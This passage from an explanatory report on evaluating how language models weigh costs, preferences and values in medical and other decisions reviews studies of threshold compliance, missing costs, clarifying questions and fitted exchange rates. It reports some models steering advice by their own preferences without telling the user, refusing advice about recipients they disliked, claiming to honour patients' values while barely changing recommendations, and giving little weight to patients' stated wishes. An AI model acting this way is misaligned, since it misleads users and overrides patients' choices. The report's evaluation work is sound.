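Real records contain outcomes but not reference probabilities, so only part of the method works for most real decisions. The evaluator can still estimate the average residual from outcomes alone, because the actual loss from an action, averaged over many patients, approaches its expected loss. The evaluator totals the losses from the model's own choices, subtracts the total that the choices implied by its stated probabilities would have produced, and divides by the number of patients. If 1,000 patients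 have a total loss of 900 units under the model's choices and 700 under the implied ones, the residual is about 0.2 per patient. The evaluator must know every patient's outcome whichever action was taken, and the sample must be large, since single outcomes vary much more than probabilities do.

Belief loss can't be recovered this way, because it depends on the best action anyone could have taken on the same evidence. To find that action, the evaluator still needs probabilities estimated from similar patients, and those estimates can contain errors. Artificial cases don't fully remove this problem. In the clinical task, the reference probability came from each patient's recorded symptoms, but the model saw only the written note. If a note left out a symptom, the model would have a belief loss for not using a fact it never received.

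## Testing whether the model applies stated costs and notices missing ones

An evaluator without reference probabilities can still test how a model handles costs by comparing the model's answers with each other. The evaluator keeps the evidence about a case fixed and changes the costs and the way the prompt describes them. The model's probability should stay the same, because the harm a mistake would do doesn't normally make the event more or less likely. Its action should follow from that probability and the stated costs. If the prompt leaves out a cost that the decision depends on, the model should point out that it is missing instead of choosing.

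### One student in eight wordings

Yamin and colleagues ran all three checks in their October 2026 training study. They took 20 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and phishing websites, and turned ten records from each into short prose descriptions. One of these describes the failing student from the earlier example. They first asked five times for only the probability of the event and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the same description with a set of costs and asked for both a probability and a decision.

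The costs came in five pairs, which put the threshold at 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% or 90.9%. The student's costs of 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout give the lowest of these. The prompt never mentioned the threshold. The model had to work it out from one of eight wordings, which fall into four kinds:

| Kind of wording | Versions | The student's case at a threshold of 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
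| Protective action | Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 for certain, or lose 1,100 if the student drops out |
| Hedge | Bet, trading contract | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the student drops out, or decline |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Flat fee or contingency fee, selling now or holding out | Take 100 for certain, or 1,100 only if the student drops out |
| Abstract ratio | Relative losses, relative rewards | One mistake is ten times as costly as the other |

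All of these wordings describe the same decision. In the protective wording, for example, a missed dropout still costs 1,000, because paying 100 would have prevented a loss of 1,100. With 200 descriptions, five cost pairs, eight wordings and two repetitions, testing each way of prompting a model took 16,000 prompts.

### Two kinds of error, and noise

Belief distortion error measures how far the probability moves once the costs appear. It is the average absolute difference between the probability the model gives alongside its decision and the average it gave from the evidence alone. Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that differ from the best action under the probability in the same reply. Suppose a model puts the student's risk at 90% when it sees only the evidence, and then gives one of these replies at a threshold of 9.1%:

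| Reply once the costs appear | Change in probability | Decision contradicts the reply's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| 88%, offer support | 0.02 | No |
| 88%, hold | 0.02 | Yes |
| 5%, hold | 0.85 | No |

A test that scored only the final action would count the last two replies as the same mistake, even though one model failed to apply the costs and the other applied them correctly to a probability that had fallen sharply.

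Some movement in the probability is just variation between runs, so the researchers estimated how much distortion a perfectly steady model would show. Let σ_C be the standard deviation of the probabilities a model gives when deciding, and σ_A that of its probabilities from the evidence alone. The reference is an average of five answers, so its variance is σ_A²/5, and the expected absolute difference between two such numbers is

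floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

If both standard deviations are 0.10, the floor is about 0.09. The researchers remove it by subtracting its square from the square of the measured distortion, because independent sources of variation add as squares. A measured distortion of 0.20 then leaves an excess of √(0.20² − 0.09²), or about 0.18. The formula assumes the noise follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true of models that answer in round numbers.

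Two of the wordings, the bet and the intervention, make the measures harder to interpret. Because a bookmaker's odds carry information, someone who sees a bet paying ten to one may reasonably conclude that the event is unlikely, but the study counts any such adjustment as distortion. The intervention wording mentions both the loss avoided by acting and the loss incurred by holding. A model that counts both will halve the threshold, from 91% to 45% in the most extreme case, and the study will record decision errors that come from misreading the sentence. An evaluator who reuses this design should report each wording separately and be more cautious about blaming the model for errors that appear only in these two.

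### Six small models before and after training

The researchers tested three Gemma 4 models from Google and three Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, all small enough for an organization to run on its own hardware. When the prompt allowed no reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same reply. Random choices would do so half the time. The larger models did hardly any better than the smaller ones.

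Letting the models reason first reduced the error to 5–8% of cases for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B, but the three smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15–50% of cases. Excess distortion was 0.16 to 0.24 without reasoning and 0.10 to 0.27 with it. A shift of 0.20 can raise a student's risk from 5% to 25%, past the two lowest thresholds.

They then trained the models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Each example gave the model's own average probability from the evidence alone, followed by the action that probability implied under the stated costs. One set of examples contained only the answer, and the other included the reasoning and the calculation. Neither set used the real outcomes, so a model that put the failing student's risk at 5% would learn to hold at a threshold of 9.1%. This training makes a model's actions consistent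 with its probabilities but does not make those probabilities more accurate.

To test whether the models had learned the rule or only the format, the researchers kept five subjects out of training: wildfires, gamma-ray signals, room occupancy, online purchases and heart disease. They also trained each model eight times, leaving out two wordings each time. In some runs, both wordings were of the same kind, such as the bet and the trading contract, so the model was not trained on anything similar. In other runs, a similar wording stayed in the training set.

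Answer-only training reduced decision errors for every model on every part of the test. The improvement carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error on new subjects was within 3 percentage points of the error on familiar subjects. The improvement carried over less well to new wordings, and the models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases when training had left out a whole kind of wording.

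Training with the calculation worked even better on familiar wordings, where the three models that had reasoned well before training erred less than 2% of the time. But on unfamiliar kinds of wording, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason.

The stated probabilities showed the opposite pattern. Answer-only training cut their excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12. New wordings raised it by at most 0.02, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own referral form should therefore check the model's decisions on differently worded requests and its probabilities on unfamiliar illnesses.

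### When a cost is missing

For the third check, the researchers removed the false-alarm cost, the missed-event cost or both from half the cases. They replaced each removed sentence with an administrative detail of similar length, so the prompt looked just as complete. In one version of the student's case, the model reads that the support takes about 45 minutes to carry out and that a missed dropout costs 1,000. The prompt omits the cost of needless support, so the model can't calculate a threshold. The model had to give a probability, identify which costs were missing, if any, and make a decision only if none were.

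Without reasoning, the untrained models chose the correct label out of four in 11% to 43% of all cases. Half the cases were complete, so a model that always chose the label for complete cases would have scored 50%. The untrained models therefore also labeled some complete cases as incomplete, and their scores don't measure the share of missing costs they overlooked.

A single model trained both to notice missing information and to make decisions got better at the first but worse at the second. The researchers therefore combined two models. The first, which had answer-only training, stops incomplete cases and passes complete ones to the second, which was trained only to make decisions by calculation.

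| System | Correct label | Complete cases in which the decision contradicts the probability | Label and any decision both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reasoning | 11–43% | More than after answer-only training | At most 30% |
| One model, answer-only training | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| One model, training with reasoning | 59–93% | 9–50% | Lower than with answer-only training |
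| Gate and decision model | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of the six models |

For the smallest Gemma model, the combined system came within two points of the single model with answer-only training. An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested six models from 2024 on medical exam questions where the penalty for a wrong answer was eight times the reward for a right one. Using separate calls for answering, judging confidence and weighing the score raised the average result from −0.57 to −0.16. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not help (−0.60).

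The near-perfect scores for spotting a missing cost may not carry over to ordinary requests. In all eight wordings, the sentence that supplies a cost says that one choice leaves the user some amount "worse off" than the other, and the sentences that replace it never use that phrase. A model could score 99.7% by looking for it. Patients rarely describe their priorities in a fixed phrase, so a stronger test would have people write requests in their own words and have others mark which costs they could infer from each request.

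### Declining often is not weighing the costs

A model that abstains often can look careful even if its abstentions don't depend on the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions, using stated confidence thresholds of the kind Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it.

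Moon also checked, much as Sun and colleagues did, whether a model ever answered a question at one threshold after declining it at a lower one. Without the extra line, models broke this kind of rule on up to 40% of questions. They did little better when the prompt included the probability that their answer was right, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

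Larger models have shown similar rigidity on knowledge questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, and ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, still answered almost every question. Applying the threshold outside the model, to the confidence each model stated, improved all ten scores on a very hard exam at high penalties, but they stayed below zero, the score for never answering. Eleven frontier models did little better in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which included medical questions. In the triage study, however, some newer reasoning models followed stated cost ratios closely, so this weakness may depend on the task as well as the model.

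Wording also still affects frontier models' decisions. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), changing how a case was presented, without adding information about the likelihood or severity of a problem, reversed 48% to 80% of selected borderline decisions. Raising the stated likelihood to 70% reversed only 9% to 30% of them for three of the four models, and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. The samples were small (about 25 cases per model for the presentation change), and borderline decisions are the easiest to reverse.

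### When a missing cost matters

Yamin and colleagues count any decision on an incomplete case as an error, which is too strict. If the student has a 95% chance of dropping out, support is right under every cost ratio in the study, so an adviser would be wrong to withhold it until told what 45 minutes of support costs.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, state a better rule. The model should act if some action is right under every preference the user might have, and ask if no action is. The cost of asking can be added by calculating the value of information, an old idea in decision theory that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to language models:

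value of a question = expected value of the best action after hearing the answer − value of the best action now

The model should ask a question only if the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question can't be worth asking for its information if no answer would change what happens next.

Suppose half the callers to a triage line think a missed emergency is twice as bad as a needless trip to hospital, and the other half think it is ten times as bad. The first group's threshold for going to hospital is a 33% chance of an emergency, and the second group's is 9%. The table counts a needless trip as 1 unit of harm for every caller and assumes that callers answer accurately.

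| Risk of an emergency | Best single action for all callers | Expected harm without asking | Expected harm after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | Hold | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 15% | Refer | 0.85 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| 20% | Refer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 30% | Refer | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 60% | Refer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

When the chance of an emergency is 5% or 60%, both groups want the same advice, so the question only wastes time. At 20%, the callers who mind missed emergencies less would rather stay at home, so asking avoids, on average, a fifth of the harm of a needless trip, before counting the delay. If waiting for the reply did as much harm as a needless trip whenever the emergency was real, the delay's average harm would also be a fifth of a needless trip, which would cancel the gain.

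### Whether models ask

On their own, models have tended to ask users too few questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) let 21 frontier models ask simulated users up to five questions about how they liked things explained. The models asked 1.42 on average, and in 29% of cases their personalized answer suited the user less than a generic one did.

A model may ask questions and still not learn what it needs. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as shopping assistants. All of them chose well when they received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but all did worse when they had to learn them through conversation. The paper argues that users often need help working out their preferences. Similarly, a caller with chest pain is unlikely to have a cost ratio ready.

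When the prompt offers asking as an option, the newest models make the opposite mistake and ask when they should act. Li, Lin and colleagues wrote 4,320 problems about scheduling meetings, choosing apartments, allocating objects and matching people. In half of them, the model could act straight away. In the rest, it had to ask about a preference or an objective, or propose relaxing an impossible requirement. GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on problems where it should have acted. It failed on 14% of those problems and less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 22% and 4%, respectively.

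As part of the remedy, the researchers specified the form of the answer on a subset of the problems and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6% for Astra and from 85.7% to 94.2% for Sonnet 5. A triage prompt could similarly ask the model for the best advice to a caller who dreads missing an emergency and to one who dreads a needless trip, and let it ask a question only if the two pieces of advice differ.

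These studies cover explanations, shopping and planning. Few studies seem to have tested whether models ask patients or bank customers how bad each kind of error would be for them.

### Asking or declaring a default

Instead of asking the user for a cost ratio, a model can assume one, give advice immediately and state the assumption. It would tell the caller with a 20% chance of an emergency to go to hospital, and explain that this advice treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a needless trip. This avoids delay and lets her object to the assumption, but she has to notice it and understand how it affects the advice, which is a lot to expect of someone who is frightened or in pain.

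A cautious default can also do harm. At a 10% risk, a model that assumes a ratio of 10 sends every caller in the example to hospital, with an expected harm of 0.90, compared with 0.55 if it asks first. Some decisions have no action that is safe for everyone. Starting chemotherapy without being sure of the diagnosis can do lasting harm, as can waiting too long to start it, and there is usually time to discuss the choice.

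People seem willing to answer questions when nothing is urgent. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed 33 people who had used Google's prototypes for their own health questions. They valued the system's questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomized comparison with 130 other people, participants rated a version that sought more context as more helpful than the ordinary model. The system's questions were mostly about symptoms and circumstances, not priorities, and ratings don't show whether the advice was better. Typical complaints were migraines, tinnitus and knee pain, so the findings are little evidence of how a caller whose airway is closing would respond.

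Asking too many questions can be as bad as asking too few, and a fixed number will be wrong for most users. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the value of each possible question and stop when none was worth the burden of asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari (2026) chose questions adaptively to learn investors' priorities and got closer to the best recommendation within the first few questions, though the investors were simulated and presumably answered more consistently than real ones.

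Google's researchers also tried a layout that avoids some of the trade-off. It showed the best answer so far in one column and questions in another, so the user could act on that answer or improve it by responding to the questions. In triage, the model would advise the caller at 20% to leave for hospital now and ask about her priorities on the way. It could change its advice if she minds a needless trip much more than most people do.

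An evaluator can compare these policies on the same cases by penalizing each question and any delay when the event is real. The set should pair each case in which the user's answer would change the advice with a similar one in which it wouldn't. The simulated user's reply should state a cost ratio, so that the evaluator can check whether the final advice follows it. The small models gave advice that contradicted their own probabilities in at least a quarter of their direct answers. If a model does this after asking about a caller's priorities, the question has delayed the caller without any benefit.

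## Testing decisions with several kinds of outcome at stake

A cost ratio is enough when a decision can go wrong in only two ways, but many high-stakes choices involve more kinds of outcome. Suppose a cancer drug would probably add a year to a 78-year-old woman's life, but would also make her severely ill for weeks, cost her family $20,000 and leave her too weak to live alone. Neither taking the drug nor refusing it would be a missed event or a false alarm. A model that advises her has to weigh longer life against independence, comfort and money, and to understand its advice, an evaluator has to find out how much of one it would give up for another.

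### From paired choices to exchange rates

The usual method is to show the model two options, each better in some respect, and ask which it recommends. After many such pairs, a statistical model turns the answers into scores. The simplest one, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each option a single score s and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

This is the logit rule with scores in place of costs, and the evaluator fits the scores the same way. Two options with equal scores each win half the time, and an option that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. The scores rank the options but don't show why one ranks above another.

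Conditional logit adds the explanation by building each score from the option's attributes. Every attribute gets a weight, and an option's score is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights. Only the differences between two options then matter:

log-odds of choosing A = (weight 1) × (difference in attribute 1) + (weight 2) × (difference in attribute 2) + …

In this invented example, a model chooses 100 times between a drug and home care. The drug always gives a longer life than home care but always has one drawback.

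| Extra life with the drug | Drawback of the drug | Drug chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Patient can no longer live alone | 65 | 0.62 |
| 6 months | Patient can no longer live alone | 35 | −0.62 |
| 12 months | Severe side effects | 65 | 0.62 |
| 12 months | Costs $20,000 more | 55 | 0.20 |

Raising the gain from 6 to 18 months, with the same loss of independence, raises the log-odds by 1.24, so each month of life has a weight of 1.24/12, or about 0.103. Eighteen months therefore add 1.86. The log-odds for 18 months with loss of independence are 0.62, so losing independence must subtract 1.24. Twelve months add 1.24, so severe side effects subtract 0.62 and the $20,000 subtracts 1.04.

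Dividing each weight by the weight of a month gives the exchange rates. For this model, preserving independence is worth 12 months of life, avoiding severe side effects is worth 6 months, and saving $20,000 is worth about 10 months, or one month for every $2,000. As with fitted costs, only the ratios of the weights are meaningful. When one of the attributes is money, its exchange rate with another attribute is a willingness to pay, which *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers from models' choices.

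A real test needs many more pairs, and the attributes must vary independently. If every life-prolonging drug in the test also caused severe side effects, no analysis could separate the value of the extra months from the harm of the side effects. The evaluator should also keep some pairs out of the fit to check its predictions. Suppose a drug adds 20 months but takes away the patient's independence and causes severe side effects. Under the fitted weights, its net advantage is 20 − 12 − 6 = 2 months, so the fit predicts that the model will choose it about 55% of the time. If the model chooses it only 20% of the time, it treats the two drawbacks together as worse than their sum, and a single rate for each doesn't describe its choices.

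### Exchange rates behind a good average

In diabetes care, two common summaries of the same data imply different exchange rates between low and high blood sugar. A continuous glucose monitor records how much of the day a patient's blood sugar is too low, in range or too high. Time in range is the percentage of the day spent in range, so it treats all other time as equally bad. The Glycemia Risk Index weights the percentages outside the range by danger, based on clinicians' preferences. The weights are 3.0 for very low, 2.4 for low, 1.6 for very high and 0.8 for high, and a higher total is worse. An hour of mildly low blood sugar therefore counts as much in the index as three hours of mildly high blood sugar.

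The two summaries can rank the same patients differently. Suppose one patient spends 70% of the day in range, 10% mildly low and 20% mildly high, while another spends 60% in range and 40% mildly high. The first patient does better on time in range. The risk index, where lower is better, is 10 × 2.4 + 20 × 0.8 = 40 for the first patient and 40 × 0.8 = 32 for the second, so the second does better on that measure.

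Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, used both summaries to examine five commercial models. They created synthetic patients with type 1 diabetes on three forms of insulin therapy, showed the models pairs of glucose summaries, and turned each model's choices into a percentile ranking of the patients. The newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with the risk index than the older models'. But when the researchers perturbed the profiles, in some cases models weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the index.

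The correlation can be high despite this disagreement because many patients differ so much that almost any weights would rank them the same way. The disagreement matters in practice because more insulin usually reduces the highs but risks more lows. Reporting only the overall correlation would hide it, so the test should include pairs of patients who differ only in those two ranges.

### Dilemmas between ethical principles

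Some trade-offs are between things that have no natural units. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, studied conflicts between four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. A language model drafted 50 cases, and physicians edited and reviewed them. Each case offers two defensible recommendations, each tagged as promoting, violating or not affecting each principle. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

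Twelve frontier models each gave free-text advice ten times per case, without seeing the tags, and another model extracted the recommendations. Each physician chose once per case, with 20 physicians in the first version of the study and 25 in the revised one. The researchers scored a promoted principle as +1 and a violated one as −1, subtracted one option's scores from the other's, and fitted a logit with one weight for each principle. This is the method from the drug example, with tags instead of months. Because a tag records only whether an option promotes or violates a principle, not by how much, the weights can't show how much extra risk of death a model would accept to respect a refusal of treatment.

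The models were very consistent. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. In tests of three models, rewording the cases changed fewer than 9% of decisions, and reversing the values in the text changed 23%. Rerunning the original text changed 3%. The physicians disagreed with one another much more. In the first version of the study, neither option won more than 70% of their votes in 21 of the 50 cases. The models' consistency is a concern because every user of one model meets the same priorities, whereas patients of different physicians meet different ones. It isn't a fault in itself, since a single physician asked ten times would presumably be consistent too.

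In the revised version, eight models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were further from the pooled physicians than 95% of individual physicians were. These four gave autonomy 6.1% to 12.8% of the total weight, whereas the pooled physicians gave it 43.7%. The cases state what the patient or the patient's representative wants, so a model that gives autonomy less weight is more likely to recommend against a known wish.

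The percentages exaggerate how lopsided the choices are. Chandak and colleagues convert each fitted weight w into a share:

share of a principle = e^(w / 0.262) / (sum of the same term over all four principles)

The constant is 0.262 because that value best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. If autonomy has a share of 40% and nonmaleficence a share of 10%, their weights differ by 0.262 × ln 4, or 0.36. When one option promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, and the other does the reverse, the log-odds of choosing autonomy are 2 × 0.262 × ln 4, or 0.73. The decision-maker would choose autonomy about 67% of the time, which is odds of about two to one, even though autonomy's share is four times as large.

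The tags are also open to dispute. When physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking of principles for only 2. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. The study is therefore better evidence that some models are unusual than that a particular model puts a particular principle first.

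### Patients who state their priorities

A model's default weights matter less if it adjusts them when a patient states different ones. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether models do this, using two of the 22 vignettes he extracted from 98,759 notes on patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

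Basu added one sentence to each vignette, such as a statement that quality of life mattered more to the patient than length of life. Each vignette had 13 versions, made up of a control with no stated preference and 12 versions covering six preferences in both directions. Four models answered every version once, giving 104 responses, and rated how aggressive their own recommendation was from 1 to 5. The sensitivity figure is the average change in this rating from the control, divided by 4, the full width of the scale. For eight of the 12 versions with a preference, Basu decided in advance which way the rating should move.

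| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Sensitivity | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 62.5% |

All four models reported in every trial that they had acknowledged the patient's values. Basu concludes that this reassurance can hide a recommendation that has barely changed. The paper at one point describes the changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its results show that the ratings moved by 0.5 to 1.1 points out of 4, or 13% to 27%.

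Even those figures understate how responsive the models were. A model that starts at 3 can move at most two points in either direction, so its sensitivity cannot exceed 50%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached more than half of that maximum. The average also includes preferences about autonomy and the burden of treatment, which do not necessarily make a recommendation more or less aggressive. Some stability is also appropriate, since a patient with unexplained chest discomfort needs much the same tests whether or not he prefers natural remedies.

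Basu also tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on one vignette. Asking the model to score each treatment against several criteria and asking it to disclose its default priorities each raised the number of ratings that moved in the expected direction from 4 of 8 to 5 of 8, which could easily be chance. Asking it to list the patient's values first did not help. Basu acknowledges that the study is a pilot. It used two vignettes, one response to each version and a scale on which the models graded themselves.

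The paired-choice method would give a more exact test, because the patient could state an exchange rate. If the 78-year-old says she would give up two years of life to stay in her own home, the evaluator can add that statement to every pair and fit the weights again. The value of independence should rise from 12 months towards 24, while the value of avoiding side effects should stay near 6.

### Coherent preferences and their critics

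Outside medicine, researchers have used paired choices to measure models' preferences over a wide range of outcomes. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of states, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then used the choices to estimate a utility for each state, with a statistical model similar to Bradley-Terry but with normally distributed noise.

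Larger models fitted this description better. The largest had cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. They also estimated exchange rates between human lives, and found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

A mild preference can produce a rate that large. The researchers fitted a curve for each country:

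utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b

Suppose a is 0.3 for two countries, and b is 0.69 higher for one of them. If the noise in each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose that country about 69% of the time when equal numbers of lives are at stake. The other country would need e^(0.69/0.3), or 10, times as many lives to be chosen equally often. If the model responded more strongly to the number of lives, with a at 1, the same 69% preference would give a rate of only 2. The drug example has the same weakness. If a model hardly responds to extra months of life, every other attribute will seem to be worth many months.

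Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell criticise the forced choice more directly in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They asked GPT-4o about pairs of the same 11 countries, using two rating scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The researchers argue that such answers largely reflect the question format rather than a stable preference.

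Neutral answers don't show that a model treats people equally either. Developers may have trained it to avoid ranking people by nationality, and it would then choose the midpoint even if it would favor some nationalities when it had to allocate something. A system that assigns ambulances can't give a neutral answer, so a forced choice resembles its task. For a model that advises patients, declining to choose may be the best answer, because the decision belongs to the patient. Evaluators should test with and without a neutral option, report how often the model declines, and rely on the format closer to the model's real work.

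Chandak and colleagues tested their ethical dilemmas without the instruction to choose, and about 99% of the responses still recommended one option. But the prompt still listed two recommendations and the vignettes limited deferral, so a model had little room to suggest consulting an ethics committee or talking to the patient again.

### Professed values and later choices

Asking a model what it values takes less work than fitting weights to hundreds of choices, but models' reports of their own cost ratios matched their diagnoses poorly. Stated preferences can predict advice very well when the two questions are close. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five frontier models pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients and asked which they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients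 to support. The rank correlation between preferences and advice was 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

These correlations partly reflect how similar the questions are, since preferring a charity is nearly the same judgement as recommending it. The prompt for the advice also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have led them to use their own preferences. But no prompt told them to do so, and a user who asked for neutral advice would not have known that it tracked the models' preferences.

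The same preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the same with seven other models. The fitted preferences predicted 94% of new choices between outcomes. The researchers then promised the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Text written after the models were told to try harder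 won 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could detect better work. For evaluating recommendations, the result on donation advice matters more than these results on effort, because a preference that never affects how hard a model works can still bias its advice to a patient.

A model's general values predict its choices less well than its specific preferences do. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, and compared the rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to choose one value from each pair, the correlation varied widely. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers dropped those answers, the remaining rankings predicted choices much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models forced to answer an abstract question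 therefore often state a preference too weak to affect their decisions.

Giving a model its own ranking before the dilemmas did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, but mainly with short lists of values. According to Mahajan and colleagues' summary, stating the priorities improved agreement by about 23% with three values and about 4% with six. Liu and colleagues also found that models gave more weight to protective values in forced choices and to personal values in open-ended replies. A hospital that tests a model with multiple-choice dilemmas could therefore overestimate how protective the model will be in conversations with patients.

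*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* offers a reason for some of these gaps. Much of the earlier work measured broad personality traits, which predict specific actions only weakly even in people. Asking people whether they intend to do a particular thing predicts their behaviour much better. But specific questions can also predict poorly. In the games of Abels and colleagues, predictions based on simple money choices were most consistently wrong about the models' own earnings.

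### Order, wording and risk

Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever has a certain letter. Showing each pair in both orders helps, but averaging the choice rates from the two orders makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose a model's preference for the drug has log-odds of 1.0, so it would choose the drug 73% of the time with no position bias. If being listed first adds 2.0 to the log-odds and being listed second subtracts 2.0, the model chooses the drug 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, an average of 61%. Averaging the log-odds (3.0 and −1.0) recovers the preference of 1.0, as does a fit that includes a term for position.

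Wording changes the weights as well. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to choose between ordinary and premium products. Models were on average more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one had the largest effect, an increase of 248%. Similar cues affect people, so this isn't necessarily a malfunction, but it means that a fitted weight is specific to the wording used. For example, a model may give up more independence for "another year with your grandchildren" than for "a survival benefit of 12 months". The evaluator should fit the weights under both descriptions before reporting a rate.

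Choices between certain outcomes can't show how an adviser weighs risk. The drug example gave definite numbers of months, but the results of real treatments are uncertain. Suppose surgery gives an 80% chance of ten more years and a 20% chance of immediate death, and the alternative is seven years for certain. If each year is worth the same, surgery is better, with an average of eight years. A cautious patient might still choose the seven years, and two advisers who agree on every choice between certain outcomes can disagree here.

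To measure this attitude, the evaluator can vary the chance that surgery succeeds until the model switches to surgery. If death counts as 0 and ten years as 1, a model that values every year equally should switch when the chance passes 70%. A model that switches at 90% values the certain seven years at 0.9, so it is much more averse to the gamble than a model that values every year equally.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities from their paired choices carry over to gambles. They compared the utility a model assigned to a gamble with the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The difference was smaller in more capable models, both when the prompt stated the probabilities and when the model had to infer them. This gives some support for using weights measured on outcomes that are sure to happen to predict risky choices, but the gambles covered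 money and public events, not surgery. A clinical test should include risks of the size that patients face, such as a 2% chance of dying in surgery, because a model could value years of life consistently and still treat a small chance of death as zero.

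## Deciding whose trade-off the model should match

A triage model with a fitted cost ratio of 5 sends callers to hospital when their risk of an emergency is above about 17%. This describes the model's behavior, but to call the ratio too low, or the model misaligned, an evaluator has to say whose ratio it should have matched. The usual candidates are the patient, the doctor, the hospital, guideline writers and the public, and they often disagree.

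### Why the default is not neutral

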